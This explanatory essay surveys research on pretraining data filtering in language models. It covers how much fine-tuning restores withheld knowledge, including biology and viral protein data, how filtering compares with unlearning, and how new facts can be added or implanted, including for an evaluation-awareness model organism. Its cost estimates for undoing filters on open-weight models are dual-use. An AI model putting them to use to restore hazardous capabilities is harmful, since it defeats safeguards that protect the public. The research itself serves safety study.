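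The source of the corpus support also matters. In chess, Marosi and Antal stopped training a model on a related group of positions, in which a careless move would expose the king to attack. This reduced the estimated support by 63%, compared with 33% or 19% for random groups of positions. For an event, the related material would be text about its causes and consequences. A developer who removed some of that text too should be able to lower the support, but the model would lose neighboring knowledge that removing one event, instead of a whole period, was meant to preserve.

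Many facts about an event may have almost no support in the surrounding text. The chemical notation, for example, repeats a digit to mark where a ring of atoms closes, and nothing else in the notation implies this convention. A model that had not trained on those digits gave the correct one a probability of 0.0004. Escaping check in chess is different because it follows from how the pieces move, and every game in the models' training data included those moves.

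Capitals are also a more favorable case than most events. Writers mention them very often, and the association between a country and its capital stays in the text even when a model doesn't train on the answer. Marosi and Antal also left the capitals in the text as input, whereas a document filter would remove them. A one-off event may have few mentions even before filtering, and the model may fail to learn it from those that remain, for the reasons Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest.

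Removing every account of an event would probably leave a model ignorant of only some facts about it. If every account of the 1936 election were removed, a good model could probably still work out that Roosevelt won, because so much later history depends on it. It would be much less likely to know that Landon carried only Maine and Vermont, because few later events depended on exactly which states he carried.

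## How much later training closes a gap

A knowledge gap lasts only until someone trains the model on the missing text. Companies often fine-tune finished models for their own purposes, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can train it on whatever the developer left out. A filter's effectiveness therefore depends partly on how much further training a model needs to learn what the filter removed.

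### Counting the cost

Marosi and Antal filtered the programming language Rust out of the web text they used to train a model with 7 billion parameters, though about 3% of the usual amount got through. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a model trained on unfiltered text. When they continued training the filtered model on unfiltered text, it closed half of the gap after 9.4 million tokens.

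That is about 0.24% of the 3.9 billion tokens in the model's pretraining, and 2.1% of the 450 million tokens that the unfiltered model needed, starting from random weights, to reach the same accuracy. Researchers report both kinds of percentage, and the two can differ enormously because the same amount of relearning is a smaller share of a longer pretraining run. Some also report the price of the computing, which is easier to picture but changes with the hardware and usually leaves out the work of finding suitable text.

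Even a plain count of tokens can mislead, because the filtered model had already trained on 259,000 tokens of Rust that the filter missed. The 9.4 million tokens of unfiltered web text added only roughly 21,000 more, since about 0.2% of that text was Rust. In total, the filtered model had trained on 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had at the same accuracy, compared with 2.1% without the tokens the filter missed.

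Leftovers are only part of the explanation. Marosi and Antal also trained 12 smaller models, with 20 million to 300 million parameters, after removing every document they could identify on astronomy, Rust or Chinese. Eleven of them closed half of the gap with 1.9–7.5% as many tokens on the removed subject as an unfiltered model had needed.

The second half of the gap takes longer to close. The 7-billion-parameter model closed three quarters of the gap with 3.4% of the tokens needed from scratch, and nine tenths with 13%. Marosi and Antal also had the model write short Rust programs, a practical skill that it mostly recovered along with the vocabulary. At first, 18% of its programs compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After both models had trained on another 500 million tokens, the figures were 37% and 41%.

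### Returning the capitals

In their experiment on country capitals, Marosi and Antal had the model read the capitals without training to predict them. They also tested what happens when that training begins late. They took six checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining, and continued training each one with the capitals included. They repeated this with a second random seed. The goal was an average probability of 20% for the right capital among 102 candidates. This is modest, but even the models trained on capitals from the start ended at only 33% and 39%.

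| Tokens read before training on capitals began | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion or less (three checkpoints) | Not reached | Not reached |
| 1.5 billion | 15% | 22% |
| 2.1 billion | 11% | 12% |
| 3.4 billion | 1.8% | 1.1% |

A model trained on capitals from the start needed roughly 1.65 billion tokens to reach the goal, and the percentages are shares of that total. The last checkpoints therefore needed about 30 million and 18 million tokens of ordinary web text, very little of which names a capital.

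The capitals were absent from the training targets at every checkpoint, so the checkpoints differed mainly in how much else the model had learned. However, later checkpoints had also processed more sentences containing the capitals. A document filter might have reduced this advantage.

### Why an able model relearns cheaply

A model that starts from random weights uses most of its first billion tokens to learn English and what countries and cities are. A late checkpoint has already learned this, so it only has to learn the capitals.

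Marosi and Antal took a chess model that had read replies to check without being trained to predict them, and then included those replies in training. The first million tokens of this training, 0.9% of the number needed to learn the skill from scratch, shifted a third of the total probability away from illegal moves that left the king in check, mostly to king moves. The model's ranking of the legal replies did not change, so it had evidently learned which replies were good from the rest of its chess training and mainly lacked the rule that it had to respond to check.

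This took only a small change to the weights. In one model, the researchers isolated the part of the change that came from the returned examples, which was 1.5% of the overall size of the weights. When they added it to later checkpoints of the same training run, those checkpoints put 58–65% of their probability on legal moves without any training on checks. In smaller chess models, a change taken from one run had no effect when added to a run with a different seed, so the change depends on how its own run has organized everything else.

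Marosi and Antal relate the cost to a model's general ability through a quantity they call surplus. Suppose the goal is for a chess model to put 60% of its probability on legal replies to check. The researchers find an ordinary model of the same size with the same background loss as the filtered one, and see how well it does. If it puts 80% on legal replies, it is ahead of the goal by about 1 in log odds, so the filtered model has a surplus *s* of 1. The relearning cost, as a share of the tokens needed from scratch, is then roughly

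$$\text{relearning cost} = C \times 10^{-bs}$$

Here *C* is the cost at zero surplus, and *b* sets how quickly the cost falls. In chess, *C* was 30% and *b* was 1.12, so a surplus of 1 reduces the cost to about 2.3%. The same surplus reduces the cost from 24% to about 3% for choosing between words such as "is" and "are" in web text, but only from 38% to about 10% for closing rings in chemical notation. A single line fitted to all three skills in models with up to 431 million parameters predicted the costs for capitals at 7 billion parameters to within a factor of four.

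If the surplus is negative, an ordinary model with the same background loss would not have reached the goal either, so the filtered model must first improve at everything else. This probably explains why the three earliest checkpoints failed to learn the capitals, since they had been trained on at most 1.1 billion tokens and an ordinary model needed about 1.65 billion.

Starting from their best checkpoints, the chess models needed at most 0.10–0.78% of the tokens required to train from scratch. This excludes 50 preparatory steps that restored the state of the training algorithm before any replies to check returned to the training data. Including those steps raises the figure to 3.1–7.5%.

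### Why a failed test is a poor guide

Models that seem to know nothing about a subject can differ in how much training they need to relearn it. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that all scored close to models trained without the examples. Surplus correctly predicted which of the two would need less training 85% of the time, while the test score did so 53% of the time, hardly better than chance.

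In an extreme case, a model of chemical notation had been trained without ring-closing digits. After two weight updates with those digits included, the probability it gave to the correct digit rose from 0.0004 to 0.36. So a developer who tests a filtered model and finds no knowledge of a subject still doesn't know how long the gap will last once someone supplies the missing text.

Marosi and Antal tested whether well-trained models simply learn anything quickly. They scrambled the capitals, so that each country was consistently paired with another country's capital. From scratch, the scrambled pairs took only 1.3 times as many tokens to learn as the true ones. The ratio rose to 3.9 from an earlier checkpoint and 12 from the last one. General progress had thus made the true capitals much easier to learn than false ones.

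The factor of 12 probably overstates how much the model had already learned, because the false pairs were harder to learn than neutral ones would have been. A model that has read "Paris" near "France" thousands of times has to overcome that association before it can learn a different capital. Invented countries with invented capitals would have been a useful third comparison.

Training on the missing examples also improved performance on related cases less than one might expect. Marosi and Antal took a small chess model whose training data had contained no checks and trained it on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which can't be blocked because knights jump over other pieces. The model's probability of a legal reply to new knight checks rose from 57% to 90%, but it fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

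This suggests that a model will learn some facts about a missing event faster than others. A few documents might be enough to teach it that Roosevelt won in 1936, which it could largely infer anyway, but it could not work out from the winner alone which states Landon carried. This is a guess, because Marosi and Antal did not withhold a single event and then add it back.

### Whether the biology models are an exception

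O'Brien and colleagues found much more reassuring results for filtering. They fine-tuned their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models on text about the withheld biology for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and report substantial resistance to relearning it throughout. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps, and filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the ones they tested.

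Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers until the models could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. This took less than 0.2% as many tokens as pretraining, according to Marosi and Antal, and the share was smaller for larger models.

The two results do not strictly conflict. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models on 550 billion tokens, so 300 million tokens is about 0.055% of that. Reaching 0.2% would have taken about 1.1 billion, so they may have stopped about a quarter of the way there.

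But this can't be the whole explanation, because 0.2% is an upper limit and larger models needed a smaller share. *DETER* ran a test like Rathi and Radford's on a model with about 1 billion parameters, whose training data had been filtered by document. The model matched the unfiltered one after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, or about 0.0005% of its pretraining. At that share, about 3 million tokens would have been enough for O'Brien and colleagues' models, and they used 100 times as many.

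| Withheld subject | Text used for relearning | Share of pretraining | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals (Marosi and Antal, last checkpoints) | Ordinary web text | 0.5–0.9% | Right capital reaches a probability of 20% |
| Rust (Marosi and Antal) | Ordinary web text | 0.24% | Half of the accuracy gap closes |
| Medicine (Rathi and Radford) | Medical papers | Under 0.2% | Predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model |
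| Medicine (*DETER*, document filter only) | Medical papers | 0.0005% | Predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model |
| Biology (O'Brien and colleagues) | Text on the withheld subject | 0.055% | Models still resist |

The results more likely differ because the studies counted different things as recovery. In the two medical studies, the filtered model got further training on medical papers, but the unfiltered model it was compared with did not. Almost any model gets better at predicting medical papers after training on some, because it learns their layout, stock phrases and common terms. A filtered model could therefore match the unfiltered model's loss while still lacking many medical facts.

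O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge with exam questions, where greater familiarity with scientific prose helps much less. Many of the answers are also details that a fine-tuning set may state only a few times, which Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest is often too few for a model to learn them. The evidence therefore fits the idea that a filtered model learns the language of a subject almost at once but takes much longer to learn its rarer facts. None of these studies tested that idea directly. One way to test it would be to fine-tune a filtered and an unfiltered model on the same papers and track both the loss and the exam scores.

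### The price for protein models

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, measured the dollar cost of relearning. The researchers trained filtered and unfiltered models with up to 3 billion parameters, then continued training filtered models on the withheld viral proteins. Even at the largest size, restoring the lost ability to predict viral sequences cost between $47 and $79 in computing. The range is wide because they tested the model only at intervals.

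Recovery made predictions for other proteins slightly worse in models with 650 million parameters, but this loss was less than a tenth of the gap that had closed. The price also assumes that someone already has the sequences, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant data is public, but might not be for other subjects. The tests measure prediction, not anyone's ability to cause harm.

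The researchers found that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, and note that this contradicts Rathi and Radford. Some of the disagreement comes from measuring recovery as a share of pretraining. The protein models all trained on the same 315 billion tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text. In *DETER*, relearning took 130,000 tokens for the smallest filtered model and 100,000 for the largest, but as a share of pretraining it fell about twelvefold, because the largest model had trained on nine times as much text. A falling share therefore does not necessarily mean that larger models are much easier to retrain.

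The larger protein models did need more fine-tuning tokens, so a real difference remains. They improved faster with each step but had a larger gap to close. The researchers suggest that the amount of fine-tuning needed could become a serious obstacle for much larger models, though it clearly isn't one at these sizes.

The same study estimates that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs would cost about 50 dollars, and treats this as the cost of undoing their filter. But their models had not fully regained the filtered knowledge by the end of such a run, so undoing the filter would presumably cost more, though how much more is unknown.

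Developers sometimes cite filtering as a reason it is safe to publish a model's weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). AISI concludes that, for the protein models, filtering is "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning."

### Filtering compared with unlearning

A developer who finds that filtering misses too much or is too expensive might train on all the data and remove the unwanted subject afterward. As in Kaleem's experiments, the resulting model may show as little knowledge of the subject as one trained on filtered data, but it usually relearns the subject faster.

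Marosi and Antal compared the two approaches in chess models with 9.7 million to 163 million parameters. Some models had never trained on replies to check. Others had learned the skill and then lost it, either through further training without those replies or through one of two unlearning methods. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to make the unwanted predictions less likely, and the other method scrambles the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject.

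They then returned the missing examples and compared models from the point where both put the same probability on legal replies. The models that had never trained on the skill needed 5–20 times as many tokens to reach the goal. When only a tenth of the examples returned, they reached it in just 5 of 13 cases, compared with 51 of 52 for the models that had once had the skill. (Half of those 52 were already at the goal when the examples returned, so the removal had hardly lasted at all.)

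Some of the lost skill returned without training on examples of it. The researchers briefly continued training the models on ordinary chess, still leaving out replies to check. Within 12 steps, the models that had unlearned the skill through gradient ascent chose legal replies over ones that left the king in danger 81–91% of the time, while the models never trained on replies to check barely changed. O'Brien and colleagues found much the same with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology quickly undid the circuit breaking but had no effect on their filtered models. This is a serious weakness in a published model, because a user could accidentally restore the forbidden knowledge while fine-tuning on an unrelated subject.

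Filtering's advantage over unlearning varies a lot with the method. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing a document filter took only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing unlearning. Undoing the filtering took 3 times as many when the medical tokens stayed in the text but the model wasn't trained on them, and 13 times as many when they were hidden altogether. The unlearned model started out much worse at predicting medical papers than any of the filtered models, but most of that deficit disappeared almost as soon as fine-tuning began.

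Marosi and Antal found that never-trained models needed between 0.8 and 2.7 times as many tokens to learn to choose between "is" and "are" as models that had lost the skill needed to relearn it. The advantage from earlier training therefore nearly disappeared and sometimes reversed. The comparison is harder to interpret because removal had not reduced the skill to the never-trained level.

A gap also takes less training to close if the filter misses some documents. Small chess models that had trained on 3% of the replies to check needed a quarter as much training to recover the skill as models that had trained on none. Testing the finished model may therefore understate the effect of the few documents that a filter misses, because they reduce the later training needed even if the model can't yet answer questions about the subject.

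### Training against the subject from the start

*DETER* combines filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining. The researchers removed the most medical documents, up to 20% of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on documents from the most medical 5%, making that text less probable. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model:

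| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then unlearning | *DETER* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

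At the largest model size, closing the gap took more than 20 times as much later training with the combination as with the document filter alone, and this advantage grew with every increase in size. The results are not fully comparable across sizes, because the researchers used weaker suppression and a stronger token filter for the largest models. They also pretrained only one model for each setting.

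The damage to other subjects was modest. The largest model predicted general text about as well as one trained without a filter. Its loss on biology exam answers rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for the document filter alone and 1.01 for the token filter.

Gradient ascent works surprisingly well here, given how quickly it fails when developers apply it to a finished model. The researchers do not know why. It may be because a filtered model has little medical knowledge to suppress, so gradient ascent keeps it from learning more instead of covering up what it has learned.

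One of their side experiments shows how easily suppression can be superficial. A training algorithm keeps running averages of its past adjustments, and the researchers normally kept separate averages for learning and for suppression. When they used one shared set in a small model, its loss on medical papers rose by 11 nats instead of about 0.5, so it appeared to have much less medical knowledge. Yet retraining it took almost exactly as many tokens as retraining the model with separate averages, about 1.6 times as many as with the filter alone, and its performance on biology got much worse.

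Even after a twentyfold increase, the 2.09 million tokens for the largest model are only 0.010% of its pretraining, and every method the researchers tried failed within the budget they tested. On medical exam answers, the advantage over the token filter had also disappeared once fine-tuning reached 0.08% of pretraining. It disappeared sooner for the larger model than for the model half its size, so a token filter might do about as well against someone willing to train for longer.

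## Adding new facts by fine-tuning

A developer who wants to restore a filtered subject can usually find plenty of text about it, but may find only a few news reports about an event that happened after the model finished training. Even after the developer fine-tunes it on those reports to add the event, the model often can't answer questions about them.

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on an invented report that was not in its original training data: "Odile Brenner, a glaciologist born in Graz, has won the first Tarnholt Prize." Three questions test what the model has learned. "Which prize did Odile Brenner win?" is a direct question that follows the order of the report. "Who won the first Tarnholt Prize?" reverses that order. "In which country was Odile Brenner born?" takes two steps, because the model has to combine the report with the fact that Graz is in Austria, which it learned earlier.

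No single study in the literature below asks all three kinds of question after each kind of training, but separate experiments suggest roughly what would happen:

| Training text | Direct question | Reversed question | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report alone, repeated | Unreliable | Almost always wrong | Mostly wrong |
| Many rewordings in the same order | Usually right | Almost always wrong | Sometimes right |
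| Rewordings, plus varied questions and answers | Usually right | Usually right if the text includes that order | Right more often, especially in larger models |

### Why one report teaches wording

Training teaches a model to predict the next token, and the model can do that on a short report by memorizing its words in order. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that such memorization can be of little use. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters from scratch on these biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and tested it on the other half.

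The model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More than half of its correct answers were dates of birth, which every biography gave immediately after the name. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. A classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time just after the person's name, but almost every time just before the employer's name. The model had evidently tied the employer to the combination of everything that came before it, including the person's birth date, university and field of study. A question supplies only the name, so it doesn't bring out the answer.

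In the same way, a model might learn to continue "Odile Brenner, a glaciologist born in Graz, has won the first" with "Tarnholt Prize," but be unable to name the prize when asked about Brenner.

A real model should do somewhat better than 9.7%, because its training data already includes varied accounts of many other people. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave some of their invented people several biographies, accuracy also rose for people who had only one.

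Even so, fine-tuning already trained models on a single text works badly. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 invented news items for *New News*, each with five questions about its consequences. One item defined the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*) · *y*, and one of its questions was to find the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters answered well when the item was in the prompt, but poorly after fine-tuning on the item alone.

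More repetition helps only up to a point. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), Lee, Huang and colleagues repeatedly trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same documents. Its ability to draw inferences from them improved for about 20 exposures and then got sharply worse.

### What rewording adds

Allen-Zhu and Li fixed this by writing five biographies of each person, varying the wording and sentence order. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 9.7% to 96.6%. Varying only the wording gave about 41%, so much of the benefit came from changing the order. If the employer sometimes comes before the university and sometimes after it, only the person's name reliably predicts the employer. The classifiers could now read nearly all six facts as soon as the model had processed the name, which supports this explanation.

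A developer could therefore have a language model rewrite the Brenner report many times, starting some versions with her birthplace and others with her research. Using her full name instead of "she" should also help, as it did with the biographies.

Later studies found that rewording helped much less. Park and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model paraphrase each news item and then fine-tuned it on the paraphrases, which hardly improved its answers. The results may differ partly because Park and colleagues tested the model on the consequences of the news, while Allen-Zhu and Li tested for stated facts.

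Lee and colleagues offer another explanation, based on experiments in which paraphrases mainly kept a model from overfitting, or learning the exact training text at the expense of everything else. Large batches have a similar effect because each update also includes more general text. With 256 rows per batch, repeating the original document worked nearly as well as paraphrasing it for inference questions. Allen-Zhu and Li had used batches of 96.

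### The reversal curse

A model fine-tuned on 30 rewordings of a fact may still fail to answer a question that reverses the fact's order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time.'" They wrote each fact in 30 ways, always putting the name first for some facts and the description first for others.

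| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is lower partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly. The reversed results are more surprising because a model trained with the name first gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name when prompted with the description. A developer whose training sentences all start with "Odile Brenner" should expect a similar failure when asking the model who won the prize.

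Berglund and colleagues tried several remedies, none of which helped. They added other facts in both orders so that the model might learn that facts are reversible, rewrote the training data as questions and answers, tried other models, and increased the amount of data. The models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so they were able to make the inference but did not make it during training.

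Real facts show a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son. Writers presumably mention the celebrity before the parent far more often than the reverse. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they could not check GPT-4's training data.

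Next-token training is at least part of the cause. It adjusts the weights so that the model can produce the description from the name, but this doesn't necessarily help it produce the name from the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks using the text on both sides, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored zero. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead trained models on every text both forward and backward, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

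For one event, it is easier for the developer to write the fact in both orders. Adding "The first Tarnholt Prize went to Odile Brenner" trains the model in the direction that the original report leaves out. The models in these experiments are old, and newer ones may reverse facts better, but the extra sentences take almost no effort to add.

### Writing out the connections

Rewording a fact also doesn't connect it to its implications. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to supply those connections in *Synthetic continued pretraining*. Continued pretraining means training a finished model on new documents with the same next-token objective as before, and in this paper another language model wrote most of the documents.

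Yang and colleagues started with QuALITY, a reading test with 265 articles and short books, or about 1.3 million tokens. They had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each text, then write about how pairs and groups of three were related. This procedure, called EntiGraph, produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many as the source. They trained Llama 3 8B on these tokens and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions without showing it the articles.

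The model's accuracy rose from 39.49% to 56.22%, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text, up to the full 455 million tokens. Training on simple paraphrases improved accuracy much more slowly, and training on the original articles alone left the model worse than before. Yang and colleagues suspect that repeating such a narrow set of texts damaged its general command of English.

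Any facts about the articles that GPT-4 added from its own training can't easily explain the result. Without the articles, GPT-4 scored only 51.30%, less than the small model trained on the text it wrote.

Yang and colleagues explain the gain by treating facts as links. If one sentence connects A with B and another connects B with C, a model may learn both links without learning how A relates to C. In their simplified mathematical model, the source text states a share *p* of all possible links. A generator repeatedly picks two things at random and, if a chain of stated links joins them, writes out the connections along it. After *t* rounds, the share of links that the trained model knows is approximately

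$$\text{accuracy}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here *C* depends on how many pairs a chain can connect, μ(*k*) is the share of pairs in group *k*, and *a*ₖ is the chance that one round fills in a given pair from that group. Some pairs turn up quickly and others take a very long time, so accuracy rises fast at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Generated text can make the implications of a source easier to learn, but it can't add anything the source doesn't imply unless the generator contributes outside knowledge.

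For the Brenner report, the developer could add a sentence calling Brenner an Austrian glaciologist. This turns the two-step question into a direct one. It doesn't make the model better at combining facts in general, so the developer would have to anticipate the conclusions users are likely to need.

### Questions and answers

In Self-QA, a procedure from Park and colleagues, a model writes questions related to a news item, then answers them with the item in its prompt. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the questions and answers without the item. This worked better than fine-tuning on paraphrases or lists of implications. On mathematics and coding, larger models did almost as well as they did with the item in the prompt. The gains were smaller for political events and scientific discoveries.

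The layout of the training text mattered a great deal. When Park and colleagues put the news item before each question and answer, the models learned almost nothing, probably because a model can already predict the answer well from the text above it, so training barely adjusts the weights. This is a problem when training on ordinary reports and textbooks, which often state a fact at the start and rely on it later.

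Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an equal mix of generated documents and generated question-and-answer pairs in *Synthetic Mixed Training*. They worked from the same articles as Yang and colleagues and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on up to 700 million tokens. Gains from either kind of text alone flattened out, but the score kept rising with the mixture and reached 67.0%, well above Yang and colleagues' 56.22%. However, the two studies used different starting models and test instructions.

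Documents and question-answer pairs seem to teach partly different things. When Han and colleagues mixed documents about the relevant articles with questions and answers about unrelated medical records, the unrelated pairs helped. Those pairs could not have supplied the missing facts, so they must have taught the model something about recalling and using facts. Questions and answers about the relevant articles helped more, which suggests that they taught facts as well. Training on answers without a short explanation gave poor results.

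Larger models needed less generated text. Han and colleagues estimated that a 14-billion-parameter model would need 102 times as many tokens as the source articles to match a model that could look the articles up, and that a 1.7-billion-parameter model would need 813 times as many. Both estimates extend a fitted line beyond the 88 million tokens they tested, so the trend is more reliable than the exact numbers.

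Some developers already use rewording on a large scale. The 80-billion-parameter model described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) was trained on facts rewritten in several styles, including a mock chronicle that begins "In the year 1703 of Our Lord." At first, the developers reworded only the most useful sources, such as online encyclopedias, and longer training runs gave disappointing results on factual tests. They then reworded a much larger set of factual web pages. They attribute most of the final model's gains on factual questions to rewording and to finding more factual documents.

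### Context and background

A model may have trouble learning from a report on a prize if its training data included little about the subject. A September 2026 study by Lee and colleagues tested what should accompany a new document. They chose 36 documents absent from the training data of OLMo-2, an open family of models: 12 computer science papers, 12 American court opinions and 12 medical case reports. They used language models to rewrite each one as blog posts, textbook chapters, and questions and answers.

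In one experiment, they resumed the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter model and inserted this material at each of 100 training steps. Every mixture had the same number of tokens about the documents. The researchers then gave the model multiple-choice questions about facts stated in the documents and about conclusions that required inference:

| Training text | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
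| No new documents | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases of each | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and retellings | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Retellings only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Retellings explain a fact in a new setting instead of mostly changing the words, as paraphrases do. They worked better than both repetition and paraphrasing, even on facts taken almost word for word from the originals. They contained the exact answers less often than the originals did, so the gain did not come from questions leaking into them. The benefit grew with model size and was almost absent at 1 billion parameters. Even with the best mixture, the model answered more than half of the questions about stated facts incorrectly, a poor result for material it had been trained on at 100 consecutive steps.

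The researchers also tested two kinds of surrounding knowledge. *Contextual knowledge* came from the papers and court opinions a document cited. *Prerequisite knowledge* came from generated textbook chapters on the basics a reader would need. In the Brenner example, earlier articles about the prize would be contextual knowledge, and an introduction to glaciers would be prerequisite knowledge.

They measured how much each mixture increased the log-probability of the correct answer. Contextual knowledge increased it more for stated facts (6.87, against 6.68 for prerequisite knowledge), while prerequisite knowledge increased it more for inferences (3.97 against 3.88). The result for inferences makes sense, because a model that understands the basics should be better at working out consequences.

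These differences are very small, though. With the same number of tokens, more copies of the originals and their paraphrases scored higher on stated facts (7.35) than either the cited works or the textbook chapters, and about the same on inferences (3.95). The cited works also contained the factual answers about twice as often as the textbook chapters did, which could explain some of their advantage. A developer with a fixed budget would do better to spend it first on paraphrases of the report itself.

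### Changing all the weights or adding an adapter

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, which takes a lot of memory. A cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, the new matrix is

$$W' = W + BA$$

*W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. *r*, called the rank, is much smaller than *d* or *k*. *A* compresses the *k* numbers entering *W* into *r* numbers, and *B* expands them into *d* numbers that adjust the output.

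Full fine-tuning of a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns can adjust all 16,777,216 of its weights. A rank-16 adapter for the same matrix has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096), or 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many. A rank-64 adapter has 524,288, or about 3.1%. After training, the developer can add *BA* to *W* permanently or keep the adapter separate. A separate adapter is easy to switch off, which would also remove the new facts.

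*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a method researchers used to implant 11 invented facts in Qwen3.5-27B. They listed 75 types of document for each fact, such as blog posts and academic papers, and had GPT-4.1 write documents of each type. They then trained a rank-64 adapter on one pass through the documents and merged it into the model. A developer could use the same steps for the Brenner report, replacing the invented facts with ones such as her birthplace, her field and the prize.

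Training some of a model's layers teaches it new facts much better than training others. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained only Qwen2.5-1.5B's attention layers, which pass information between tokens. The model learned 1% of the new facts in its training questions. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, it learned 94%. An adapter attached only to attention layers would therefore probably teach a model to answer in the right form but not much about the event.

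### More wrong answers about other things

Fine-tuning on new facts can make a model less reliable about old ones. In the standard study, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested Google's PaLM 2-S on questions about people, places and works. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in many attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different proportions of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

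The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and its test accuracy fell as it learned them. A simple equation describes most of the variation:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

*K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model now answers correctly, *U* is the same share for unknown facts, and accuracy is a percentage. If half the training set is known and half unknown, the equation gives an accuracy of about 40.6% when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones. Accuracy falls to 36.4% when it has learned everything.

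The damage was much worse when Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on unknown facts, until it had memorized them all. The model then scored 55.8% on test questions that the original model had consistently answered correctly. A model fine-tuned for as long on well-known facts scored 98.4%.

They found that a developer could avoid most of the harm by stopping training early or removing the unknown facts from the training set. Neither is much use for adding a new event, because the event is itself an unknown fact. If training stops before the model learns unknown facts, the model won't learn who won the Tarnholt Prize.

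Two later studies reproduced the effect and suggested better remedies. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Dang, Hu and colleagues trained models on four kinds of fact about invented people, such as university and year of birth. When every training example of one kind was new to the model, its accuracy on familiar facts of that kind fell by more than half. Even a few new facts did a lot of damage if the training data included no familiar facts of the same kind. The overall share of new facts mattered less.

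As accuracy fell, the models' attention to the person's name in the question also fell, and their answers presumably depended more on the surrounding words. Adding a small number of familiar facts near the end of training restored much of the lost accuracy and attention. A developer adding the Brenner report could therefore include questions about prize winners that the model already answers correctly.

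Kaplan and colleagues challenge the idea that learning new facts inevitably causes such damage. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model's accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones.

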